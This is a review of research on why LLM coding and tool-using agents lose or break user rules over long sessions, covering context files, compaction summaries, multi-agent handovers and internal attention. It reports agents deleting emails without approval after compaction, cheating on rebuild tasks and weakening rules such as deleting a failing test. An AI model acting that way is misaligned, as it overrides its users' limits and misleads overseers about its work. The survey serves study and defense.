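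McMillan varied four features of the context file. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran most of the sessions, marked these shares of its functions:

| Feature | Versions | Functions marked |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Five places from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | One, two and four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
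| Contradicting rule in a second file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For length and contradiction, McMillan also has evidence that the effect is absent or very small. The Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, favored "no effect" by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for contradiction. There is no such evidence for position or the number of files. Compliance was 5.9 points lower with the rule at the bottom of the file than at the top, with a margin of error of about 5.9 points, so the true difference could be nearly 12. McMillan's conclusion that the study rules out effects of more than about 6 points for position and the number of files is therefore too strong.

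A clearer pattern appeared within sessions. Each further function the agent wrote went with 5.6% lower odds of compliance, an odds ratio of 0.944. Odds are the probability of complying divided by the probability of not complying. If an agent starts at 90%, the effect of fifteen further functions is

starting odds = 0.90 / 0.10 = 9

odds after fifteen more = 9 × 0.944^15 ≈ 3.8

probability = 3.8 / (1 + 3.8) ≈ 0.79

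So compliance would fall from 90% to about 79%.

This smooth curve is an average over very different tasks. When the agent added a login system, compliance showed no overall trend. When it built an analytics page, the odds ratio was 0.831 per function, which would take the same agent from 90% to about 36%. About two thirds of the sessions had at least one unmarked function, and in those sessions the first omission typically came early, at the fourth function. After that, agents still marked 55% of functions.

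Compliance also depended on the kind of file. In component files, which hold reusable pieces of a page, agents on the analytics task marked 98% of the functions that were among the first three they wrote, 66% of functions 4 to 15, and 14% of functions 16 to 23. In files for whole pages and layouts, compliance stayed high throughout. Average compliance rose again late in some sessions simply because the agent was writing more page and layout files.

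McMillan noticed the trend while analysing the data and had not planned to test it. The same downward trend appeared in a larger project and with Claude Opus 4.6, so it is probably not a fluke, but its cause is unclear. The agent chose what order to write the functions in, and it may have left the small helper functions, where a comment seems least natural, until last. The context also grew with every function, so the study can't separate the effect of more work from the effect of more tokens.

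### Is a rule lost in the middle?

The best-known result on long contexts is about answering questions rather than following rules. As McMillan recounts, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave language models a question and several documents, one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was highest when that document came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle, a U-shaped pattern known as "lost in the middle".

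McMillan looked for the same pattern across the five positions in the context file and did not find it, possibly because nothing prompts a model to look up a standing rule. The test was also narrow. A 250-line file sits near the start of a long session, so even a rule in the middle of the file was close to the beginning of the context.

If the pattern did apply to rules, a rule the developer types at step 3 would gradually move towards the middle of the context, while the context file would stay near the top. This could explain why context-file rules lasted longer in MTAC-IFBench. But position alone can't explain the difference, because the same rules did no better in the system prompt, which comes first, than in the first user message.

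### Does the decline level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that models drift only up to a point and then settle at a stable level. At each turn t of a conversation, they compared the tested model with GPT-4.1 using

D_t = KL(q_t ‖ p_t)

where q_t and p_t are the probabilities that the tested model and GPT-4.1 give to possible next tokens. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. In one task, models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules on length and tone, while the user pushed for a more casual style. In the other, based on τ-bench, the tested models played the customer.

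Divergence stayed within a fairly narrow range in both tasks. Reminding the models of their goal at turns 4 and 7 of the τ-bench conversations lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% but did not reverse the drift. In the rewriting task, the estimated stable level of divergence with reminders fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B but rose slightly for Llama-3.1-70B, from 14.8 to 15.7.

The evidence for a stable level is weaker than it looks. Dongre and colleagues fitted the equation

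D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b·D_t + noise

and interpreted a negative b as a force that pulls the model back when it drifts too far. But b would be about −1 even if each turn's divergence were a random number unrelated to the one before, because an unusually high number is normally followed by a lower one. Their estimate for Llama-3.1-70B without reminders is −1.05. A slow upward trend hidden by noise would also give a negative b, so the test can't rule out gradual decay. Divergence from GPT-4.1 is also a different thing from breaking a rule, since a model can word its answers differently and still obey.

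MTAC-IFBench gives more direct evidence, which suggests that some models level off within ten turns and others don't. Claude Opus 4.6's per-rule success fell by almost six percentage points between the first turns and turns 5 and 6, then stayed at about 76%. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6-Plus also had most of their decline by turns 5 and 6, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept falling until the end. The kind of rule may matter as well, and the next section covers Gamage's study of how well models follow prohibitions over many turns.

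### Returning to an earlier task

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang et al., 2026) studies what happens when a user sets a task aside and comes back to it. In one case, the user asks the agent to back up a data file before deleting it. The conversation then moves on to Japanese literature and Bauhaus architecture. Later, the user asks the agent to resume the earlier task and delete the file, but doesn't mention the backup.

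Their benchmark, SCAR-Bench, has 103 such cases, covering email, finance, files and other areas. Each case comes in four versions, with a short or long conversation in between, and with the rule restated or not at the end. Each model attempted every version five times. The table shows how often each model completed the task but broke the rule.

| Model | Short, restated | Short, not restated | Long, restated | Long, not restated |
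|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

GPT-5.5 broke the rule more often when the conversation was long and the user didn't restate the rule. It rarely did so when only one of these conditions held. Shen and colleagues call it a GHOST event (short for "Governance Hazard from Overlooked Safety Constraints across Turns") when a model completes a case safely if the rule is restated after a long conversation but unsafely if it isn't. This happened in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's matched pairs, and in 6.8% to 27.8% across all seven models.

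This design controls for more than the coding studies do. There is only one rule, and the agent does no work during the conversation, so neither an accumulation of rules nor finished work can be the cause. The wording of the final request alone is unlikely to make the model treat it as a complete new instruction that no longer requires a backup, because the short version uses the same words and GPT-5.5 almost always made the backup there. The number of tokens is also an unlikely cause, since a "long" conversation here has 56 to 160 messages but only about 6,000 tokens, a tiny part of a modern context window. The change of subject may be what matters, but Shen and colleagues did not vary it separately from length.

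They also prove a theorem about what happens if such opportunities keep coming. Suppose that, as long as no violation has happened yet, the chance of one at opportunity k is at least ε_k. Then

P(no violation in n opportunities) ≤ (1 − ε_1) × … × (1 − ε_n) ≤ exp(−(ε_1 + … + ε_n))

If the sum of the ε_k grows without limit, the right-hand side approaches zero, so a violation is eventually certain. A constant risk meets this condition. If the risk instead halves each time, starting from one half, the agent has about a 29% chance of never breaking a rule. The theorem also applies to an agent whose compliance never fades, so a first violation late in a session is not by itself evidence of fading.

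Shen and colleagues built a defense called STAR-Guard. When the user states a rule, a language model stores it with the kind of task and action it applies to. When a later request matches, STAR-Guard adds the rule to it. A conventional program then checks each tool call. If a call would break a rule, the program either carries out the missing step first or blocks the call. With STAR-Guard, GPT-5.5 broke no rules in the long version where rules were not restated, and its rate of safe completions rose from 76.3% to 94.0%.

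For the small model Qwen3.5-4B, adding the stored rule to the request cut violations from 31.1% to 4.3%, without any check on tool calls. A general reminder cut them only to 28.0%. So the models could usually follow the rule, but often didn't apply it unless it appeared next to the request. All the rules in SCAR-Bench require one action before another, which a program can easily check, so the results may be worse for vaguer rules.

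### Rules that summaries leave out

In SCAR-Bench, the rule was still in the context when the agent broke it, but compaction can remove a rule from the context. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. Once the session passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it and the user sent a message such as "continue". Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

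The summary omitted the rule in 75 of the sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). When the summary kept the rule, the agent deleted emails in only 2 of 25 sessions (8%). When the user restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. A misleading summary may be part of the reason. In one session, the summary changed the request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional emails and spam.

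Wang and colleagues inserted 15 rules into long conversations and had several models summarize the conversations. On average, the summaries kept only 17% of the rules. Some of the conversations were made by joining more than a hundred separate chats, so a summarizer might treat a rule from the first chat as no longer applicable. But retention was also low in real coding sessions, where no method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 rules that developers had written in GitHub issues.

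In one setting, summaries kept about 90% of the rules from 10,000-token conversations and far fewer from 100,000-token ones, although the summaries were about the same size. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) also found, with four models, that a summary's length hardly depends on the length of its input. Summaries of longer sessions therefore leave more out. Rules near the end of the conversation survived most often, possibly because they were closest to the instruction to write the summary.

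Stronger models keep more instructions when they summarize a session. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* examined 44 real Claude Code sessions and found that the next summary kept 81% of the user's 269 instructions. Summaries lost only 6.2% of the descriptions of what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. The retention rate for those last two kinds, about 64%, is a fairer comparison with Wang and colleagues' 28.6%. In the web shop, a summary would be much more likely to keep "add a gift note" than a rule against touching the migrations folder.

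The same paper tested three rules against cheating in tasks where agents had to rebuild an existing program: don't copy it, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The models had explicit instructions to include lasting constraints in their summaries, but the average summary by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Across models, the average number of missing rules rose from 0.92 in the first summary to 1.93 in the tenth and 2.65 in the thirtieth. Each summary builds on the last, so a lost rule rarely returns. The rise may also partly reflect which models compacted most often, because the averages for late summaries come only from runs with many compactions.

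A lost rule doesn't always explain a violation. In these runs, cheating began before the first compaction, when the rules were still in the context. An agent that is already cheating may also have less reason to include the rules in its summary. The doubled odds of a violation when a summary omits a rule therefore don't show whether the omission or the cheating came first. The inbox test is better evidence that losing a rule causes harm, because restating the rule cut violations by more than half with the same summaries and mailbox. *Governance Decay* (2026) measured both rule loss and the forbidden tool calls that followed, across seven model families and four compaction methods.

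Ordinary benchmarks can easily miss this problem. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000 did not measurably change task scores. The agent can reread its files to find out what it was building, but a rule the user typed into the chat may exist nowhere else.

Wang and colleagues found that a separate list of rules largely solves the retention problem. A small model read only the user's messages and copied any rules into the list, which the harness attached to each summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the rules. On questions with two possible answers, one of which broke the rule, models complied about 54% of the time with the summary alone and 93% to 96% with the list attached.

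### Rules passed between agents

A coding agent may also hand part of its work to other agents, each with its own context. If the main agent asks a second one to store the gift note but doesn't pass on the rule about migrations, the second agent may never see the rule. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines constraint drift in such systems as a safety rule's loss of "operational force". A rule has this force if it is available when an agent acts, applies to the authority under which the agent acts, can be checked against the action's effect, and leaves enough evidence to reconstruct why the action was allowed.

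Li and colleagues describe five ways this can fail. A summary may drop or blur the rule (memory drift), or permission to read files may turn into permission to edit them (authority drift). Private data may leak through messages between agents (information-flow drift), and a log may record a deletion without showing who authorized it (accountability drift). A system may also make its results look better by weakening a rule, for instance by deleting a failing test (utility-induced drift). These failures include more than a rule fading over time, because several could happen at the first handover.

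Their data cover only leaks of private information. In 4,979 recorded runs of multi-agent systems, private data appeared in the final output 27.2% of the time and in messages between agents 68.8% of the time. A simulated filter on the final output cut leaks there to 2.9% but left leaks between agents at 68.8%, so checking only the final answer would miss most leaks. Li and colleagues did not measure how often agents fail to pass on a rule, or whether this happens more in longer chains of agents. To find out, researchers could give the first agent a rule, let it delegate the work, and record whether it passes the rule on and whether the second agent obeys it.

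## Which kinds of rule do agents break most?

Voria and colleagues found that coding agents follow some project rules every time and others never, so the broken rules may have something in common. They might require something the model wouldn't do by habit, or they might be prohibitions, since compliance with prohibitions declined faster than compliance with requirements in one large experiment. The evidence for the habit explanation is much stronger.

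### Rules that oppose the model's habits

Suppose an agent starts work on the web shop without receiving its context file. If the task needs no change to the database, the agent will leave the migrations folder alone. It will probably run the tests before committing, because coding agents often do. It would then break only the rule against `print` and score 67%, having followed two of the three rules without reading them.

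In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such coincidences from the score. The team, based mainly at ByteDance's AI research group Seed, collected 642 rules, starting from context files and contributor guides in public projects. They wrote 60 multi-turn coding tasks and placed 25 to 35 rules in each, spread over the system prompt, tool descriptions, skill files, the project's context file and the user's messages. A typical task gave the agent occasion to obey or break only 10 to 27 of them. Twelve models attempted every task three times, producing 37,616 pass-or-fail verdicts on 256 different rules.

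Huang and colleagues tested what models do by default by having nine models do tasks with a rule withheld. The team labelled the rule against-prior if at least five of the nine went against it. These reruns settled the label for 287 rules. For most of the others, the team relied on labels it had assigned earlier, and 36 labels have no recorded origin.

Against-prior accuracy is then

AP-Acc(a) = Σ z(a, i, r) / N(a)

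where z(a, i, r) is 1 if agent a followed rule r in task i and 0 if it broke the rule. The sum covers only against-prior rules, and N(a) is the number of verdicts on those rules. If `print` is the default, the agent without a context file scores 67% on ordinary accuracy and 0% on this measure.

| Model | All rules | Against-prior rules | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 7.3 |
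| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0% | 71.9% | 7.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 3.6 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 76.7% | 71.7% | 5.1 |
| Hy3 | 76.2% | 70.8% | 5.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76.1% | 70.0% | 6.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 69.8% | 5.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 73.6% | 67.7% | 5.9 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% | 7.4 |
| StepFun-3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% | 5.9 |

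Every model did worse on against-prior rules, by 5.81 points on average. This understates the effect of habit, because the "all rules" column also contains the against-prior rules, which make up 51.7% of the verdicts. Overall accuracy is a weighted average:

all rules = 0.517 × against-prior + 0.483 × other

The difference in compliance between against-prior rules and the other rules is therefore about 12 points (5.81 / 0.483). Models followed roughly 72% of the against-prior rules and 84% of the others.

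Models still followed most of the rules that opposed their habits, so written rules do change what agents do. Some of the 72% is still coincidence, however, because the "against-prior" label is based on what most of the nine test models did, and a model with an unusual habit can satisfy such a rule out of habit. McMillan's `// @tracked` comment avoids this problem, since no agent added it without the rule.

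The size of these scores depends heavily on the judge. GPT-5.2 took part in about 87% of the verdicts, and when Claude Opus 4.7 rejudged a sample of 116 cases, the two agreed on only 62.1%. But the direction of the result doesn't depend on the judge, because every model also did worse on against-prior rules in the 5,013 verdicts produced by scripts alone. For those verdicts, the same calculation as above gives a gap of about 16 points between against-prior rules and the others.

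Against-prior rules might also be harder for some reason unrelated to habit, since Huang and colleagues compared different rules with each other. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, kept the rule the same. They used 194 Italian cards from the game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using a few closely related words. When two small open models didn't know which words were off limits, only 25% to 34% of their descriptions happened to avoid them. With the forbidden words in the prompt, Gemma 3 4B complied in 91.2% of cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b complied in 97.4% when it could reason first and in 72.2% when it couldn't. A prohibition can evidently overcome a strong habit, at least in an answer of 30 words. (The next section covers what naming a forbidden word does inside a model.)

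### Which families of rule fail

Huang and colleagues also sorted the rules by subject:

| Family | Rules followed | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative limits | 82.6% | 8.6% |
| Tool use | 81.6% | 9.5% |
| Conditional logic | 80.9% | 12.4% |
| Code style | 79.2% | 15.7% |
| Workflow | 76.0% | 26.3% |
| Output control | 70.9% | 27.6% |

Eleven of the 12 models did worst on output control, a family that includes rules on the format and language of what the agent delivers. In one case, two agents wrote an extra documentation file although a rule explicitly forbade it. In another, an agent's final message copied the language and formatting of the project's files, which broke a rule on which language to use. *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of conversations with several turns and many rules, also found that models follow instructions about meaning far more often than rules about format.

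Models followed conditional rules surprisingly well in *Harness-IF*, given how often models broke such rules in AGENTIF. The models in *Harness-IF* are newer, but the rules and judges also differ, so it isn't clear how much models have improved.

Agents broke demands and limits at similar rates. Demands are requirements and minimum amounts, which an agent can break only by doing too little, and agents broke 23.8% of them. Limits are prohibitions and maximum amounts, which an agent can break only by doing too much, and agents broke 20.8% of them. Demands accounted for 77.1% of all failures and limits for 20.8%, mainly because the tasks contained more than three times as many demands. Agents broke only 9.4% of the rules that stated a preference, probably because many of these describe what models already do.

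The 77.1% figure can still help a team decide what to check, because most violations the team encounters will be missing steps. But it is weak evidence of whether agents find requirements harder to follow than prohibitions.

High compliance with prohibitions can also be a sign that an agent does too little, because it may not get far enough to break them. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, tested 16 agent systems on customer-service and sales work, such as refunds and bookings. 165 of the tasks prohibited certain actions or changes to records. The agents respected all of these limits in 91.2% of runs, but they respected the limits and did everything else correctly in only 66.8%. Banerjee and colleagues point out that a forbidden action may be absent because the agent rejected it, because the agent failed to act at all, or because the harness never offered the necessary tool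 at that turn.

### When two sources disagree

In a separate pilot, Huang and colleagues tested which source of instructions models follow when two sources conflict. They wrote four pairs of incompatible style rules and put the two rules of each pair in different sources. In other runs they swapped the rules, so that neither source always had the easier one. Across nine older models, 889 runs clearly followed one source over the other.

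They analysed the results with the Bradley–Terry model, which people also use to rank chess players. Each source i gets a strength s_i, and the chance that source i beats source j is

P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j))

The estimated strengths were 0.65 for the project's context file, 0.60 for the user's message, 0.57 for the system prompt, −0.53 for tool descriptions and −1.29 for skill files. A rule in the context file would beat one in a skill file about 87% of the time, but would beat one in the user's message only slightly more than half the time. The estimates for the top three sources are too close to rank them reliably.

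This result rules out a simple effect of position, at least for these models, because the user's message comes last but only ties for first. It also conflicts with OctoBench, in which agents usually followed the user over the context file. Neither result establishes a general ranking, because the pilot's conflicts concerned only style and only six of the nine models individually showed the same order of sources.

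In the main experiment, where the rules didn't contradict each other, agents followed 78.6% of the rules in skill files and 73.6% of those in the system prompt. The comparison is rough because the two sources held different rules, but it suggests that agents can follow a skill file well until another instruction contradicts it.

### Do prohibitions fade while requirements hold?

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether one kind of rule weakens sooner than another during a session, which counting violations across many tasks can't show. The 4,416 trials covered 12 models, each acting as an agent investigating a fault in a web application. At turn 2, the model read a policy file with eight formatting rules, three requirements and five prohibitions. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed incident report,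 and a script checked the report against all eight rules.

Mistral Large 3's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while the model included the required incident number every time. Gamage concludes that compliance with prohibitions declines over a conversation while compliance with requirements persists. The results for single rules, available for four models, are more mixed. The table gives the percentage compliance at turns 5 and 25.

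| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required: end with a set tag | 100 → 100 | 47 → 33 | 43 → 87 | 100 → 100 |
| Required: begin with "STATUS:" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 57 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Required: include the incident number | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Forbidden: bullet points | 73 → 20 | 60 → 10 | 77 → 63 | 100 → 100 |
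| Forbidden: code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Forbidden: headings | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Forbidden: first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 |
| Forbidden: the word "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 |

The models kept following most of the prohibitions. The decline in compliance came almost entirely from the ban on bullet points and, in Mistral Large 3, the ban on code blocks. Qwen 3.5 also broke the closing-tag requirement in more than half of its responses at every depth. Nemotron followed all three requirements more often in long sessions than in short ones.

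Gamage reports a statistically significant difference between how often Mistral, Qwen and Nemotron follow requirements and how often they follow prohibitions, and interprets this as all three breaking prohibitions more often. But the test statistic doesn't show the direction of the difference, and the published rates support this interpretation only for Mistral. Averaged over all rules and depths, Mistral followed 99% of requirements and 82% of prohibitions, Qwen 79% and 85%, and Nemotron 84% and 91%.

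These figures come from sessions with three tools. In other sessions, Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools that the agent didn't need, about 10,000 tokens in total. With these added, compliance with the ban on bullet points at turn 5 was 10% rather than 60% for Qwen, and 50% rather than 73% for Mistral. Gamage tested two other models with neutral tool descriptions that were at least as long, and these reduced compliance much less. The amount of text therefore can't be the whole explanation, though nobody has run this comparison on the models that stopped following the bullet-point rule.

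### The reverse result on DeepSeek V4 Pro

A preregistered replication on DeepSeek V4 Pro found the opposite. At a conversation depth of 10, the model followed the requirement 0% of the time and the prohibition 39% of the time. The replication used 1,800 sessions and was part of a larger project with 9,000 more, which tested rules built around bracketed command words such as RESOLVE, AWAIT and FATAL.

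The replication reports a difference of roughly 106 points between the two studies, from 67 points in favor of requirements to 39 in favor of prohibitions. That somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because Gamage's 67-point gap comes from turn 16, and Mistral's gap at turn 10 was 47 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate of 0% at one depth also doesn't show whether the model gradually stopped following the requirement or had never followed it. But the result does show that requirements don't always outlast prohibitions.

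The same project sorted violations by whether the model knew the rule it was breaking. Every violation of a rule with command words counted as knowing, and every violation in the control sessions counted as ignorant. This split is less informative than it looks. If the control sessions never contained the rule, as their name suggests, the model could only break it in ignorance. If "knowing" only means that the model could restate the rule, that label shows no more here than it did in DriftBench.

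The project's most useful finding may be a flaw in its own method. Some of the filler text used to lengthen conversations repeated the vocabulary of the rules word for word. Longer sessions contained more filler, and so more accidental reminders. In the original sessions, 60.6% of responses were ambiguous, meaning they neither clearly obeyed nor clearly broke the rule. Most of this ambiguity disappeared in 200 further sessions with neutral filler. Any study that lengthens conversations with borrowed text could have the same flaw, which could make a rule look more durable than it is.

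### What explains the disagreement

How often agents break rules depends partly on the model. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only 2 of 363 trials under the same policy file that Mistral and Qwen often violated, and Gamage couldn't establish why. Models also break the same rule in different ways. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested a ban on using a certain letter, among other rules. GPT-5.2 failed 493 times, but in 443 of those cases it used the letter while explaining that the request was impossible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 288 times and gave such an explanation only once, but a script that searches for the letter marks both kinds of failure the same way.

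Rules that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the others, so failures must depend partly on the rules themselves. For the 242 rules that all 12 models in *Harness-IF* had a chance to follow, each model's success rates correlated with the group's average at 0.57 to 0.89.

Gamage suggests that models follow a rule for longer if obeying it adds visible text to their output. Each time the model writes the incident number, it adds an example to its context that later responses can copy, whereas avoiding a bullet point leaves nothing to copy. This explanation fits Mistral's behavior but not Qwen's, because Qwen often dropped the closing tag, which would be just as visible as the incident number.

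Avoiding something can also leave a pattern for a model to copy. *StateWise* (2026) tested small models in conversations where the user later withdrew some rules, and found that the models sometimes kept obeying the withdrawn rules, especially simple ones such as using no commas or no digits. A model can imitate several earlier paragraphs without a comma, just as it can imitate an earlier response full of bullet points. Gamage acknowledges that an early violation may have led to later ones. Copying its own text could therefore make a model keep obeying a rule or keep breaking it, but this doesn't explain why models would follow requirements better than prohibitions in general.

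Habit explains more of the pattern. Gamage's users asked for a technical report, where models tend to use bullet points, so the rule against bullet points required the models to stop doing something they would otherwise do constantly. The rule against the word "however" is also a prohibition, but following it takes little effort.

A field study allows a more direct comparison because its prompt contained both a requirement and a prohibition opposing the same habit. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations in which an agent running on GPT-4o helped young adults think about their careers. The prompt told the agent not to be "overly agreeable" and to ask gently challenging questions. The agent praised or reassured people in 51.7% of its turns and challenged them in 1.2%. With an earlier prompt that didn't ask for challenges, the challenge rate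 was 1.1%. The two versions had different participants, but it is hard to see any effect of the instruction to challenge them.

The same agent did better on rules that were easy to check. It kept 72% of its replies within a limit of two sentences and used the scripted ending in 98% of sessions. Nepal and colleagues argue that models follow such rules, perhaps because developers train and test models on them. But the agent often broke another easily checked rule. The earlier prompt told it to ask one question at a time, and it asked several at once in 39% of its turns. GPT-4o is an old model, so these rates may not apply to current agents.

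Following a rule may also prevent the agent from delivering its result. Gamage's formatting rules all allowed the agent to write the report, so this conflict can't explain why the bullet-point rule failed there. It may well explain why no agent refused unaided in RepoComplianceBench, where obeying the ban meant delivering nothing. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, describes a similar case involving a file that began with a notice that its contents were confidential and under embargo. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and MiniMax analysed the file in full without mentioning the notice, while GPT-5.5 and three Claude models passed the test. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that some models hold back even when that means giving up the result.

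Agents break a rule more often when it opposes what they would do without it. This held for all 12 models in *Harness-IF*, including on the verdicts that needed no judge model. The evidence doesn't show that agents generally break prohibitions more often than requirements. Mistral Large 3 does, but DeepSeek V4 Pro breaks requirements more often, and the two failure rates in *Harness-IF* differ by only three points.

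The wording of the web shop's three rules is therefore a poor guide to which one the agent will break. The team could learn more by running the gift-note task a few times without the context file. If the agent uses `print`, skips the tests or edits a migration in those runs, it is more likely to break the corresponding rule when the file is included.

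## What happens inside the model between reading a rule and acting on it?

Habit helps predict which rules an agent will break, but it doesn't explain how a model can have the logging rule in its context at step 14 and still write `print`. Researchers have proposed three explanations. The rule may get too little attention among thousands of other tokens. The model may register the relevant information but write the same thing anyway. Or naming `print` in the rule may make the model more likely to write it. All three would lead to the same `print`, so researchers have started to look at the computation inside models to tell them apart.

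### Probes, steering and attention

A language model processes text through a series of layers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, has 28. Each token is represented by a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. After the last layer, the activations of the latest token determine the probabilities for the next token.

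Attention works as a weighted average. The model gives each earlier token j a score s_j, which depends on that token and on the one it is processing now, and turns the scores into weights:

w_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n))

The attention weights add up to 1, so a longer context tends to leave less weight for a rule, but the rule can still get most of it if its tokens score high enough. If all scores were equal, a rule of 20 tokens would get 1% of the weight in a context of 2,000 tokens and 0.02% in a context of 100,000. But if each of the rule's tokens scored 10 points higher than every other token, the rule would get about 81% of the weight even in the longer context.

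A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. They could record activations at many points where the logging rule applies and many where it doesn't, train the probe on some of these, and test it on the rest. If it predicts well, the activations contain information about whether the rule applies. But the model may not use that information, and the probe may have learned to detect something else, such as nearby code that handles errors.

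Researchers change the activations to test whether a model uses the information. In steering, they add a direction v to the activations h with strength c, giving h + c·v, and check whether the output changes. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another, for instance from a run without a rule into a run with it. All of these methods require access to the model's internals, which outside researchers generally have only for open models.

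### Does the rule get too little attention?

Gamage found that Mistral Large 3 broke a ban on bullet points more often in longer sessions. Gamage attributes this to "attention dilution" but measured only the models' output. Consistent with that explanation, failures across 4,004 trials rose with the number of tokens in the context, while the number of turns made no detectable difference. But length alone can't explain why descriptions of cloud-computing tools caused more failures than neutral ones. The cloud tools may have drawn more attention away from the rule because they resembled the task, but nobody has tested this.

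*StateGate* (2026), which proposes a way to control agents over long chains of steps, assumes that dilution occurs, with the chance of a model responding to a constraint approaching zero as the context grows. It then derives that compliance falls exponentially with the number of constraints. The derivation treats the constraints as independent, like the formula p^n in the section on scoring. Because it assumes dilution, it is not evidence that dilution occurs.

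Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how quickly a prompt's effect on the activations fades. Xiang took pairs of prompts that differed in a single word, in phrasing or in language, and followed both with the same human-written passage. Any difference between the activations in the two runs then had to come from the prompts. In trained models, beyond the first layers, the difference shrank roughly as

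t^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7

where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. With α = 0.6, ten times as much text leaves about a quarter of the difference. Untrained models with the same architecture forgot more slowly (α of about 0.2 to 0.5), so training apparently speeds up forgetting. That may be useful, because the passages had nothing to do with the prompts.

Xiang also raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens to cancel the dilution. This stopped the decay, at least in models at an early stage of training. A mild boost made models follow instructions more often, but they predicted text slightly less well and started to repeat the instruction in their answers. This is causal evidence that more attention to an instruction can increase compliance. It is weaker evidence that a lack of attention causes violations, because extra emphasis might help even when the original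 attention was sufficient.

The study's theorem doesn't prove that models must forget their prompts. Under certain conditions, it limits the remaining difference to a constant times P(log t)^(L−1)/t, for a prompt of P tokens and a model with L layers. The constant is so large that the limit is uninformative at the lengths Xiang measured. Those lengths were also short, about 2,000 tokens, and one of the main models, Pythia-160m, has only 160 million parameters. Most importantly, nothing in the passages made it useful for the model to refer back to the prompt.

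A coding agent does have a reason to look back, and recall tests show that models can do so. A question about the logging rule directs attention to it, however much text lies in between. Attention may still be the problem at step 14, but probably because nothing in the code prompts the model to look for the rule, not because the model can no longer find it. In that case, the first explanation is close to the second.

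Attention weights are also easy to misread. Models often give a lot of weight to the first token of a text even though it carries no useful information, and Xiang found the weights to be a misleading measure of how much of the prompt reaches the activations. Low attention on a rule therefore wouldn't prove that the model had ignored it.

### Does the information fail to reach the action?

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) gives an early version of the second explanation. In its experiment, Gemma2 27B, a model from 2024, chose repeatedly between buttons that gave unknown average rewards. A standard algorithm for this task scores each button by its average reward so far, plus a bonus if it has had few tries, and presses the button with the highest score. The model had to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right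 button in 87% of its written calculations. But after a correct calculation, it pressed the right button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it made the greedy choice, meaning the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried.

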